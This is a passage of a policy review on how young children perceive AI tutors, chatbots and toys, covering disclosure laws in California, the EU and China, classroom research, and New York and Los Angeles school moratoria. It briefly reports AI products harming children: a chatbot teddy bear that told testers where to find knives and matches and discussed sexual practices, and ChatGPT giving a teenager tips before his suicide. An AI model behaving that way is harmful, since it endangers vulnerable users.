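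An experiment with adults supports this worry. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, by Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...," had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The English standards forbid unjustified confidence, so a compliant tutor still has to express doubt. "This answer might be wrong. Check it with your teacher" would be plain enough for a six-year-old, though she might not check.

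A direct test with young children would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give several classes the same reading tutor for a month in four versions, with or without "I" and with or without claims to have feelings. They would then ask the children what the tutor can feel, check whether they accept a wrong answer from it, and count how often they tell it something personal unprompted. If the pronoun made no difference to any of these, the department could drop the rule against "I" and keep the others.

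### Voices, animals and warmth

Voice is a harder problem in early schooling. Many six-year-olds can't read well enough to use a chatbot by text, so the tutor has to speak. If voice makes a machine seem more human to children, as it does to adults, the youngest pupils will always be exposed to one of the strongest human-like cues. The rules on phrasing, names and avatars don't cover voice. A developer could make the voice flatter, but that might have drawbacks.

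In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling* (2017), Jacqueline Kory Westlund and colleagues had a robot read a picture book to 45 children with an average age of five. The robot used a lively voice for about half of them and a flat, synthetic-sounding voice for the rest. The two groups said they liked the robot about equally. Children who heard the lively voice looked more engaged, borrowed more from the robot's story when they retold it, and told longer versions several weeks later. Among children who answered the robot's questions, those who heard the lively voice also learned the new words better.

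However, warmth doesn't always help. In *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (2015), James Kennedy, Paul Baxter and Tony Belpaeme used a robot to teach primary school children about prime numbers. Children learned significantly from a robot that only followed a teaching strategy, but not from one that added social behavior to the same strategy. This may be because a sociable robot distracts children from a task like arithmetic, whereas a lively voice is part of telling a story well. If so, the right amount of warmth depends on the lesson, and a single rule for all products can't account for that.

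Neither experiment shows that a tutor has to claim feelings to teach. A tutor can read "The horse galloped away!" expressively or cheerfully say "You found the r!" without saying "I." The objection about learning is therefore a reason not to make tutors dull, but only a weak reason to reject the English rules, which allow enthusiasm about the book and the child's work.

A more practical difficulty is keeping the language simple. The department's model sentence contains "system," "generates," "curriculum" and "data," and few first graders could explain any of these words. The rules on phrasing are the same for six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds. The tutor can often avoid referring to itself, for example by saying "Please say that again" instead of "I didn't hear you." This is harder when a child asks a direct question such as "Do you like horses?" The answer has to be something like "No.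 This is a computer program, and it can't like things." A child who is used to hearing every speaker say "I" may wonder what "it" refers to. Developers would have to test such sentences with children, as the standards' section on testing calls for.

Replacing a human avatar with an animal would not solve much. The review of chatbot design found that children also responded socially to animal and tree characters, and the objection in the standards applies to any character that suggests identity or agency. Teachers may find this strict, because classrooms are full of talking bears on posters and in reading schemes, but those bears can't answer a child who talks to them. Using the animal only as a character in the story, and never as the tutor's voice, would avoid most of the problem while keeping most of the charm.

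### The privacy cost of watching for attachment

The software has to analyze what a child says about herself to notice that she is becoming attached. Under the standards, products should record pupils' inputs and the replies, track how much personal and emotional content each pupil shares, and detect signs of distress. Chantler-Hicks, in *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress*, reports that Phillipson cited well-known cases that had raised fears of a link between unregulated chatbots and self-harm. That is a serious reason to monitor a fifteen-year-old's conversations. Monitoring a six-year-old's conversations with a reading tutor is likely to bring less benefit, though she might still tell the tutor that somebody hurts her at home.

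To limit the intrusion, the department says that teachers' reports on emotional engagement should not directly reveal what a pupil said. Products should store only what monitoring and safeguarding require, restrict access to authorized staff and use the information only for those purposes. But the department also asks products to log prompts and replies, which conflicts with storing little. A child's remark about her parents' quarrel remains in a company's system even if her teacher sees only a number.

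Some of the warning signs also fit young children badly. Repeated greetings and a reluctance to end the session may indicate dependence in a teenager, but a six-year-old may just enjoy making the tablet say hello. False alarms are even more likely when the software mishears children. In a school where 200 pupils each use an AI tutor five times a week, wrongly raising a concern in one session out of a hundred would send the safeguarding lead ten mistaken alerts a week. A busy safeguarding lead may start to skim the alerts and miss a real concern.

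Monitoring by people also has drawbacks, and teachers in England already pass on worrying remarks to the safeguarding lead. But a teacher hears the tone of voice, remembers that the child was laughing a minute earlier, and forgets most of what doesn't matter, whereas software keeps a record. The rule against inviting disclosure reduces this problem, because an AI tutor that never asks about a child's feelings will store less about them. A school could reduce it further by using AI tutors with young pupils only when an adult is close enough to hear, and by having the software delete recordings at the end of the lesson unless it has raised an alert.

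The child also has to know that someone may find out what she says. The standards refer to a code from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, under which a company should tell children clearly if it is monitoring them. This is a difficult idea for a six-year-old. One Scottish eight-year-old trusted Alexa with secrets because it had no mouth. He would be wrong to trust a compliant school tutor in the same way, since it is supposed to pass some secrets on. Telling him "Your teacher can find out what you tell this computer" would be more useful than a sentence about curriculum data.

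## Telling children that the machine is not human: disclosure laws and classroom lessons

England's standards for schools try to keep AI products from sounding like people. Lawmakers elsewhere mostly let a chatbot sound like a person as long as users are told that it isn't one, which lawyers call disclosure. California has passed some of the most detailed disclosure rules for children, and it rewrote them within a year.

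### California's companion chatbot law

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship across conversations. The law can cover products that aren't marketed as friends. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 867* (2026), general-purpose models such as ChatGPT can also be companion chatbots. Many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats.

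The law leaves out three kinds of product:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance or internal research
- video game characters that can talk only about the game
- stand-alone speakers that work as voice assistants, don't sustain a relationship and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response

The exclusion for speakers matters most in early schooling, because many more of the five- to seven-year-olds in Pew's survey had used a voice assistant than a chatbot. The law probably exempts a speaker that sets timers and reports the weather, but probably not one that remembers a child's birthday and consoles her after a bad day. Newer versions of Alexa may therefore lose the exemption that older ones had.

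Under California's companion chatbot law, a company that knows a user is a minor has to tell her that she is interacting with AI. If the conversation continues, it also has to remind her at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that she should take a break. For users in general, the company has to give notice only if a "reasonable person" would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting Requirements* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply that test. Anyone injured because a company broke these rules can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

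Few five-year-olds will talk to a chatbot for three hours without stopping, so most would get only the initial disclosure. The law doesn't require a company to say the disclosure aloud, use words a child knows or repeat it the next day. The company also has to know that the user is a child, and a girl using her mother's account may look like an adult.

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a second law that fixes some of these problems. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must determine a user's age or give every user the main protections meant for children. From 1 July 2027, they must give children the notice in suitable language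 and format, and repeat it periodically in long conversations. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. By default, the chatbot can't remember earlier conversations, and a session ends after an hour.

The new law also deletes the old rules for known minors, apparently six months before their replacement begins. The deletion has no date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, while the new notice requirement starts in July. Between those dates, only the "reasonable person" rule would remain. Since no adult would mistake a talking cartoon panda for a human, its maker might not have to give a five-year-old any notice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) reports that the industry group TechNet had raised concerns about overlap with SB 243 before the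 law passed. The deletion removes that overlap, but the six-month gap looks like an oversight.

### AI toys and the ban until 2031

SB 243 doesn't mention toys, but its definition applies regardless of what a product looks like. Gabbo holds open-ended conversations, and Curio's toys can remember earlier ones, so they seem to meet the definition. A company that markets a toy for three-year-olds would find it hard to deny knowing that its users are minors.

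California has since gone much further. On the same day in September, Newsom signed SB 867, the moratorium on chatbot toys. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) gives the final text, which forbids anyone to make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot. The bill uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which confirms that lawmakers thought a toy could contain one. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The ban should start on 1 January 2027 and expires on 1 January 2031. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* reports that the bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1. Padilla, who wrote the bill, called it a pause to get the protections right.

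Disclosure can't prevent some of the dangers behind the ban. The committee's analysis describes tests in which a teddy bear called Kumma told researchers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual practices with them. A child could follow such directions even knowing that the bear is a machine.

Opponents objected mainly to the bill's breadth. The Civil Justice Association of California argued that the definition of a toy could cover products that aren't mainly toys. The California Retailers Association asked that stores be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final text contains no such condition.

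The ban also has gaps. It lets families keep toys they already own. A storytelling panda would be banned inside a plush toy but legal on a tablet, because an app isn't a physical product. A manufacturer might also remove a toy's memory and argue that it can no longer sustain a relationship. Removing the memory would at least prevent the false memories that such a toy might give a child about her own past.

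### European and Chinese rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued in July, list voice assistants, educational chatbots, AI companions and robotic pets among the products covered. The law doesn't cover simple automatic replies that don't use AI.

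The guidelines are not binding, but they are much more specific than SB 243 about how to inform people. The information has to come no later than the first interaction, and if children may use the product, the information has to be child-friendly and easy to understand. For voice products, the Commission suggests a spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant," with periodic reminders in longer conversations where appropriate. A tone alone is not enough, and neither is a sentence in the terms and conditions.

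Companies don't have to tell people they are dealing with AI when this is already obvious. The test is whether it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect," a standard few five-year-olds meet. If regulators considered only adults, they could exempt most talking toys. According to the law firm Covington, however, the draft guidelines took account of a product's target audience and whether it might include children. Under that approach, a toy maker would find it hard to rely on the exception.

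China's rules are closer to California's in scope. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A reading tutor that discusses only the book would presumably not be covered. The requirements include measures against addiction and extra protection for minors (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

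China also bans platforms from offering minors virtual partners or relatives, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. The ban on relatives matters more for a five-year-old, who might well want a virtual grandmother who is always free to talk. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) summarizes an earlier draft, which also had rules on telling users that they were dealing with AI and on alerting them after two hours.

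| Rule | Products | What a child must learn | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots, if the company knows the user is a minor | That it is AI and not human | No set time for the first disclosure, then every three hours | In force, but the rules for minors are due to end on 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Companion chatbots open to minors | That it is AI, in suitable language | Repeated periodically in long conversations | Signed, with the notice required from 1 July 2027 |
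| EU, Article 50 | Most AI that interacts directly with people | That it is AI, in child-friendly form | By the first interaction | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures | Services for continuing emotional interaction | That it is AI (December 2025 draft) | Alert after two hours (December 2025 draft) | In force since 15 July 2026 |

### What changes when children are told about a robot

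The laws are based on the assumption that a child who learns she is talking to AI will think or act differently. Caroline van Straten, Jochen Peter, Rinaldo Kühne and Alex Barco tested a similar assumption in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), in which 144 children aged eight and nine interacted with a Nao robot. Some learned that the robot lacked intelligence, self-consciousness, emotions, an identity of its own and an understanding of other people. A control group didn't receive this information.

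The informed children saw the robot as less alive, less human-like and less similar to themselves. They also trusted it less and had less of a sense that somebody was there with them. But they felt just as close to it as the other children did.

Telling children about a robot can change what they say about it. Some of the change may have been politeness, since a child who has just heard that a robot has no emotions knows what answer an adult expects. But politeness less easily explains why closeness stayed the same. Perhaps feeling close to a robot doesn't depend much on believing that it has a mind, just as a child can love a teddy bear she knows is a toy. Or perhaps closeness after one meeting mostly reflects how much fun the child had. A study that lasted several months could distinguish between these explanations, because the fun would wear off over that time.

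The content of the message probably matters as well. Van Straten and colleagues noted that earlier research had found little effect from telling children that a robot is mechanical, which makes sense if children already know it. Hardly any of the Scottish pupils classed a smart speaker as human, yet most said that it had feelings or might have them. SB 243's reminder that a chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" would have repeated what nearly all of them already believed, but many would have learned something new from being told that it can't feel sad.

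The children were at the upper end of early schooling. Five-year-olds may find the message harder to grasp, but they may also have heard less about robots from films and friends, and so be more willing to accept an adult's explanation.

Some evidence suggests that preschoolers change their minds about a machine when they can see how it works. In *Remote Control and Children's Understanding of Robots* (2011), Mark Somanader, Megan Saylor and Daniel Levin showed four- and five-year-olds a robot that moved toward goals. Children who saw that someone was steering it by remote control attributed fewer properties of living things to it than children who thought it moved by itself. Nobody can give children the same demonstration with a language model, because although the company's staff shaped how it talks, no one chooses its words as it speaks.

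### Lessons about AI in preschool and kindergarten

A lesson can go into more detail than a notice. In *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Randi Williams, Hae Won Park and Cynthia Breazeal taught preschool and kindergarten children with PopBots, a kit for building and training a small social robot. The children taught the robot the rules of rock-paper-scissors, used examples to train it to sort foods, and had it make new versions of a tune. Their median score on tests of what they had learned was 70 percent.

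The researchers also asked the children what they thought of robots before and after the activities. The younger children came to see robots as toys that were smarter than themselves, while the older ones came to see them more as people who were not as smart as themselves. Children who did well on the tests tended to think of robots as people, and those who did badly, as toys.

This result counts against the hope that understanding AI will stop children from seeing it as a person. But the children may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the lesson. They had watched a robot learn from examples, and most of the things they already knew could learn were people and animals. The robot was also a friendly companion in the activities, so the lesson may have encouraged them to see it as a person while teaching them how it worked. A teacher who wants children to know that a machine has no feelings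 probably has to tell them, because they won't work it out from how it sorts foods.

Practice with simple machines may help more. In a 2008 study, *Does It "Want" or "Was It Programmed to..."?*, Sharona Levy and David Mioduser followed six kindergartners through five sessions of programming a robot. When the robot obeyed a single rule, most children explained its behavior mechanically. When the tasks got harder, most combined mechanical and psychological explanations, as if the robot also had wishes. With more programming experience, they moved back toward mechanical explanations.

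A sample of six children is too small to show how common this is, but the pattern suggests that children use psychological language when a mechanism gets too complicated to follow. A language model is far more complicated than any robot a kindergartner can program, and most adults couldn't explain why it produced a particular word. So children may go back to talking about what a chatbot wants, even after a good lesson on simpler machines.

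Older pupils seem to become more skeptical. Stefania Druga and Amy Ko (2021) found that children aged about seven to twelve grew more doubtful about how intelligent "smart" devices were after training and programming their own smart programs. This is useful if children overestimate what Alexa knows, but a child who doubts a machine's intelligence may still believe that it likes them. None of the studies of these lessons tested whether a child would later tell a chatbot a secret.

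### Why a notice may not work

The most obvious problem with a written notice such as "You are interacting with an AI system" is that most five-year-olds cannot read well enough to understand it. A screen-free toy also has nowhere to show it. SB 1119 requires a format that suits a child, so the notice should be spoken for the youngest users.

But children may not understand a disclosure when they hear it. Diane Liebert and colleagues (1977) studied television advertisements for toys that came in pieces. Fewer than a quarter of the children, who were in kindergarten to second grade, understood the standard phrase "some assembly required," while more than twice as many understood "you have to put it together." The Commission's sample sentence, "This is an AI-powered assistant," is closer in style to the first phrase. In Jayathilake and Ma's review, the youngest children didn't understand chatbots'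 disclaimers about being AI.

A child who understands the disclosure may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The European rule is meant partly to keep people from relying too much on AI, but a child who already thinks that machines know more than people may take "I am an AI" as a reason to believe the next answer. The children in Van Straten's study trusted the robot less, but they had also heard that it lacked human intelligence, which none of the laws requires a company to say.

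Repeating the notice could make things worse. The Commission warns that people get used to notices and stop paying attention to them, and a child may come to hear "I'm an AI" as a greeting. Having the AI deliver the notice is also a problem. If an AI panda tells a child in a warm voice that it has no feelings and then says it missed her, she has no reason to believe the first statement over the second, since both come from the same source. SB 1119 deals with this better than SB 243 because it targets claims to have emotions as well as requiring the notice.

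The deeper objection is that a child may know the machine is not human and still feel attached to it. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, cites a study of six- to ten-year-olds in which 46 percent said that an AI assistant could think and 65 percent said that it could be a friend. If the same children answered both questions, at least 19 percent said it could be a friend without saying it could think. Telling these children that it has no mind wouldn't necessarily change their view of the friendship. Nor would telling a lonely child that her companion is a program make her less lonely, and 48 percent of the children in the study said the assistant would be good to spend time with when lonely.

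Radesky and colleagues want companies to limit human-like design itself. They argue that a product should build rapport only to serve a specific purpose, such as tutoring, and never to create attachment for its own sake. This puts the burden on the company, which can change its product, whereas a notice that the product is AI leaves a five-year-old to correct her own feelings. If a toy says "I love you" every night, telling her at the start of the evening that it is AI is a weak remedy.

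### What parents and teachers can say

Telling children that the machine is not human can still be useful. The failures concern short, general statements that come from the machine, and an adult can do better. An adult can use words the child knows, ask the child to explain them back, return to the subject the next week, and wait for a good moment to raise it. For example, when a toy doesn't respond to a child who says she is sad, her father can explain that it didn't hear her because its microphone doesn't work while it is talking. That is more useful than a lecture on language models, and it might keep her from deciding that the toy doesn't care about her.

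The experiments give some idea of what such explanations should contain. Van Straten's results favor telling children what the machine can't do over telling them what it is, and Liebert's favor using ordinary verbs. A parent might say, "It can say 'I'm sad,' but it can't feel sad. People made it talk like that." To address trust, the parent might say, "It sometimes gets things wrong, and it doesn't know when it's wrong." A teacher can demonstrate this by asking a chatbot something only the class would know, such as what was for lunch, and letting the children judge the answer.

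Radesky and colleagues also recommend regular conversations about why companies make these products. A young child can understand that a company wants her to keep playing, even if the topic sounds too advanced for early schooling. Such a conversation might have helped the girl in the Washington study who questioned the price of a toy's memory as if the toy had set it.

Still, the case for adult explanations relies on studies of different situations. The children in Van Straten's study were older and met the robot once. Those in Somanader's saw a remote control, and the six kindergartners in Levy's had a researcher's attention for five sessions. None of these studies followed five-year-olds who used a language model at home while a parent or teacher kept explaining it. Researchers could ask some kindergarten teachers to hold a five-minute talk every week, while other classes heard only the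 product's own spoken notice. After two months, they would ask the children what the chatbot can feel and, more importantly, whom they told the last time they were upset.

Many parents may never talk with their children about AI. In a Common Sense Media survey, about 47 percent of children aged nine to twelve said that a parent or guardian had never talked with them about AI safety, according to PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk...* (2026). Parents of younger children, in early schooling, may see even less reason to raise the subject. Schools could reach children whose parents don't, but teachers aren't present when a child talks to an AI toy at bedtime.

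## New York and Los Angeles: keeping generative AI away from young pupils

A school can also keep chatbots out of the classroom instead of explaining them to six-year-olds. On 2 September 2026, New York City's public schools, the largest district in the United States, imposed a one-year ban on generative AI for pupils through eighth grade (about age fourteen). Hours later, officials in Los Angeles, the second-largest district, revealed that they had blocked generative AI on school devices for pupils of every age.

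Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it a month later, but by May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The first bans were mainly a reaction to a chatbot that could do pupils' homework. The new ones follow a broader campaign by parents against technology in schools, and they also cover children too young to have much homework.

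New York's first plan for 2026 was much looser. A draft published in March sorted uses of AI by traffic-light colors and put nearly all pupil use under yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. In April, protesters delivered a moratorium petition with more than 2,200 signatures, ArcaMax reports. In June, 29 of the 51 members of the City Council asked for an immediate pause. In a letter posted by the advocacy group Class Size Matters (2026), they complained that officials were promoting dozens of new AI products to schools. One was Google's chatbot Gemini, which prompted children as early as third grade to use AI when they wrote or drew. Chancellor Kamar Samuels conceded that the draft had "missed the mark" and asked principals to stop buying software over the summer.

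### What New York's moratorium covers

The final policy affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the district's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It starts with 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds. High schools may try five approved AI programs with up to 50,000 students in total.

The moratorium applies to "student-facing generative AI." In New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the district defines generative AI as software that produces something new, such as writing, pictures or sound, when a user asks for it. It doesn't define "student-facing," but Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) gives chatbots and tutors that respond to prompts as examples. A second policy, issued at the same time, limits screens. Together they have roughly these effects in a first-grade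 classroom:

| Tool | Allowed in 2026–27? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot such as ChatGPT, used by a pupil | No |
| A companion chatbot | No, in any grade |
| A reading program on a pupil's own tablet, without generative AI | Only if the district has approved it centrally or it is an assessment |
| An eye-tracking device that lets a disabled pupil type | Yes |
| A program that helps a pupil learning English talk with the teacher | Yes |
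| AI that a teacher uses to plan lessons | Yes, if it meets the district's safety rules |

Speech-based reading tutors are the hardest case. The best known is Amira, which 222 New York schools were using when the moratorium began. A child reads aloud, and the program gives feedback. K-12 Dive describes it as a cartoon avatar that records sessions so that teachers can review them. Amira's makers call the program "she" on a page for New York teachers. The mayor's education adviser, Ailish Brady, said that the AI in Amira and in products from the publisher HMH would be turned off. Schools will have to drop any product whose AI can't be turned off. HMH replied that its elementary reading program has no AI that pupils use, and Amira's makers asked the district how the policy would affect them.

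Amira mainly listens to children read, so it is unclear what would be left of it without AI. But recognizing speech doesn't create new content, so a tutor that recognized a child's words and answered with recorded hints, like the Google speaker in Xu's storybook experiment, would seem to fall outside the district's definition. Companies also keep adding generative AI to older software, including the predictive text in email. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), the Stanford education researcher Victor Lee predicts "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which nobody is sure whether a tool is allowed.

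For the youngest pupils, the limits on screens matter more than the moratorium. From 2-K through second grade, children may not use a computer or tablet individually, with exceptions such as assessments and centrally approved e-books. A first-grader therefore couldn't normally practice reading with Amira on a tablet even if Amira contained no AI. The screen policy refers only to computers and tablets, so a speaker with recorded replies would seem to fall outside both policies, even if it had a name and called itself the child's friend.

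Disabled pupils keep any assistive technology listed in an Individualized Education Program or a 504 plan, legal documents that set out the support a school must give a child. The district also promises disabled pupils and those learning English other tools they need to take part in class. Richard Buery, who heads the antipoverty charity Robin Hood Foundation, criticized the policy as a blanket ban "without exceptions," but that overlooks these provisions. Doubts about enforcement are better founded, because officials announced no clear way to check that schools comply. The head of the teachers' union worried that teachers would have to work out afterwards whether their software was allowed.

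### How Los Angeles blocked AI on school devices

In Los Angeles, senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that they acted in the spirit of a unanimous school board vote in June to limit screen time. Board members learned of the moratorium at the first meeting of their new AI committee. Parents who had come to demand one rewrote their speeches to give thanks instead. The board members did not object to the restriction, but Nick Melvoin was uneasy that the board hadn't authorized it.

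The block covers an estimated 378,000 pupils. Dale explains in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that filtering software stops school laptops from opening any website or app it classifies as an AI tool, and that tablets have a similar restriction. On a family's own device, the filter works only while the child is signed in to a school account.

The moratorium changed almost nothing on paper for children in early schooling. The previous rules already limited AI to pupils aged thirteen or over who had completed lessons on digital citizenship, so the new ban took it away from teenagers. The change for six-year-olds came from the screen policy, which keeps pupils off devices until second grade.

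Even the ban on AI is incomplete. Google now puts an AI-written summary above many search results, and Los Angeles responded by telling pupils not to interact with these summaries. A teenager might be able to follow that instruction, but a second-grader who has just started using a school laptop may not know which part of the page an AI wrote.

### What has happened since September

Other districts are under pressure to follow. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium. In October, EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) described mixed reactions from education experts and students to the Los Angeles restrictions. Education Week reports that Google plans to give schools a switch for turning AI on or off. This could make such policies easier to carry out.

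The main decisions are still to come. The Los Angeles committee has meetings scheduled until 7 April 2027 and is due to recommend a policy by the end of the school year. New York is forming a coalition of students, parents, teachers, officials and experts, which should deliver its recommendations in April 2027.

### The reasons officials gave

New York officials talked most about learning. Samuels argued that children learn by struggling with a problem until they get it right, as a first-grader does when sounding out a word, and that a machine can take this struggle away. Mayor Zohran Mamdani added that children need human connection. He also said he had not seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor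 Samuels*, 2026).

New York addressed screen time in a separate policy, but in Los Angeles the ban grew out of concern about it. A district spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would stay in place while the district reviewed how AI is used in teaching and what safeguards it needs.

The mayor's speech and the council members' letter both raised privacy. The letter cited a state audit that found the district's handling of pupils' data violated New York law, and mentioned more than 100 data breaches in recent years. AI reading tutors raise a specific privacy concern because they record children's voices. Robbins (2026), in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*, reports that the Santa Fe and Los Alamos districts in New Mexico refused to use Amira for state-required reading assessments, citing pupils' privacy.

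Mental health was one of the council members' reasons, and it probably explains why New York bans companion chatbots even in high school. *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (Klein, 2026) describes these chatbots as offering pupils emotional or mental health support.

The worry that young children may mistake a machine for a person played almost no part in either city's case for restrictions. It appears neither in New York's policy nor in the council members' letter, and Los Angeles officials did not include it in the reasons they gave reporters. The closest argument, about human connection, concerns how children spend their time. A child who knows that Amira is a program still loses ten minutes with her teacher when she reads to it.

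Research on what children believe about machines can therefore do little to settle whether the moratoria are justified. Even if psychologists proved that no six-year-old takes a chatbot for a person, Samuels's argument about sounding out words would be just as strong. And if good evidence of learning gains appeared, New York would have little stated reason to keep an AI tutor out of first grade, even one that behaved like a friend. The district currently reviews software for privacy and security, and it plans to look at bias, fairness and teaching value. Unlike England's standards, it doesn't mention checking whether a product poses as a person.

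### The case for waiting

The mayor overstated the lack of evidence. The storybook trials did find gains in comprehension, but most of the trials lasted only a session or a few weeks, and many used scripted replies. A school can learn very little from them about how a year of practice with a language model affects a first-grader. A district that buys such a product for hundreds of schools is effectively testing this without a comparison group.

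Young children also can't choose for themselves. A six-year-old doesn't know what a voice recording might reveal about her in ten years, and she can hardly refuse an assignment. Her parents can decide against an AI toy, but they have much less say over what happens in class. Lincoln Restler, a council member, said dozens of parents had complained to him the previous year that schools were teaching their children to read by having them speak to AI programs. Schools make many decisions without asking children, including which books they read, but books don't record children, and teachers have had generations to learn how books affect them.

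Waiting also does little harm to children's ability to learn to use AI. A child who first tries a chatbot at twelve will presumably master it quickly, and the chatbots of 2026 will be long out of date by then. Mamdani compared AI to a kitchen, where a six-year-old is too young to use the stove but a sixteen-year-old can learn. The comparison supports waiting, but many parents let a six-year-old stir the batter while they stand beside her, so it also supports a less strict approach, such as supervised use.

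A pause might also improve the products. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group that wants caution about AI in schools, argues that restrictions push companies to remove the worst features of their products. This is plausible for a customer as large as New York, particularly if the district tells companies what it wants changed. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, hopes the moratoria will give people time to work out how to build safe products for schools, though she would rather leave such decisions to schools or communities than have a large district impose one rule on everyone.

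### The case against it

Children can put off learning to use chatbots for longer than they can put off learning to read. A child who struggles with reading in first grade may find every other subject harder by third grade. If an AI tutor that listens to her read every day would help, a year without it matters. In one recent trial with primary pupils, a chatbot helped the weaker readers most. New York's exceptions don't cover a first-grader who reads badly, speaks English at home and has no diagnosed disability, and a child with dyslexia may have to wait for an assessment before she qualifies.

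Supporters would answer that she should have a human tutor. Sandra Martinez Roe, a Los Angeles parent who opposes AI in schools, told Education Week (2026) that the district needed more nurses, therapists and teaching assistants: "We need humans." More staff would probably help most. But banning software doesn't by itself add staff, so the effect on struggling readers depends on what schools do with the time and money they save.

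Neither city can control what happens at home. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, predicts that children from wealthier families will learn to use AI anyway while poor children fall behind. This is not very convincing for six-year-olds, who are unlikely to suffer a lasting disadvantage from a year without chatbots. A more serious problem in early schooling is that children will keep talking to Alexa and to toys without anyone explaining these machines to them. New York requires two 45-minute lessons on AI each year in high school, but Hidalgo (2026) points out in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* that the announcement describes none for younger pupils. Yet in the same announcement, a council member praised "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8."

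The strongest objection on New York's own terms is that the city may learn little about young children from the year. All five pilot programs are in high schools, and the city can't judge whether six-year-olds should read to AI from how it affects sixteen-year-olds' essays. The April report will also come before the school year ends.

The city could still learn from the 222 schools that used Amira. Pupils continue to take reading assessments, so officials could check whether first-graders' progress slowed in those schools compared with similar schools that never had it. The comparison would be imperfect, because schools that chose Amira may have had more struggling readers to begin with, and all schools cut screen time that year. A better test would be to choose a few dozen volunteer schools by lottery, let them keep a reading tutor under close supervision, and compare them with the volunteers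 that were not chosen. Parents would need to agree, and researchers could test the children's reading and ask them what they thought the tutor knew and felt.

### China's lessons from first grade

China has combined restrictions with teaching. In May 2025, a committee of the Ministry of Education released two sets of guidelines for primary and secondary schools, one on teaching about AI and one on using generative AI. Under the first, primary pupils try out technologies such as speech recognition and image classification, while older pupils learn how AI works and do their own projects. The second forbids primary pupils from using open-ended content generation on their own but lets teachers use it in class where appropriate. Beijing required its schools to give at least eight class hours of AI education a year from autumn 2025, starting with six-year-olds.

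Neither New York nor Beijing allows a young child to chat alone with a language model at school. New York's restriction depends on whether the software generates content, while China's depends on how open-ended the software is and whether an adult is in charge. A tutor that generated questions about one picture book would break New York's rule, but it might be acceptable in China because the child couldn't freely change the subject.

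A Chinese teacher could also let the class expose a chatbot's limits by asking it what was for lunch. It is unclear whether New York would count this demonstration as student-facing, even if only the teacher typed.

Children can apply lessons of this kind at home, so the lessons address unsupervised use better than a ban does. But the PopBots study gives reason to doubt that learning how a machine works will stop young children from seeing it as a person. The guidelines also begin with primary school, so they don't apply to the four- and five-year-olds who talk with the chatbot Doubao in Chinese kindergartens.

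New York could add lessons about AI for young children without ending its moratorium. A teacher can, without using a chatbot, ask a class whether Alexa minds being shouted at, and many of the children will have a voice assistant at home to draw on.
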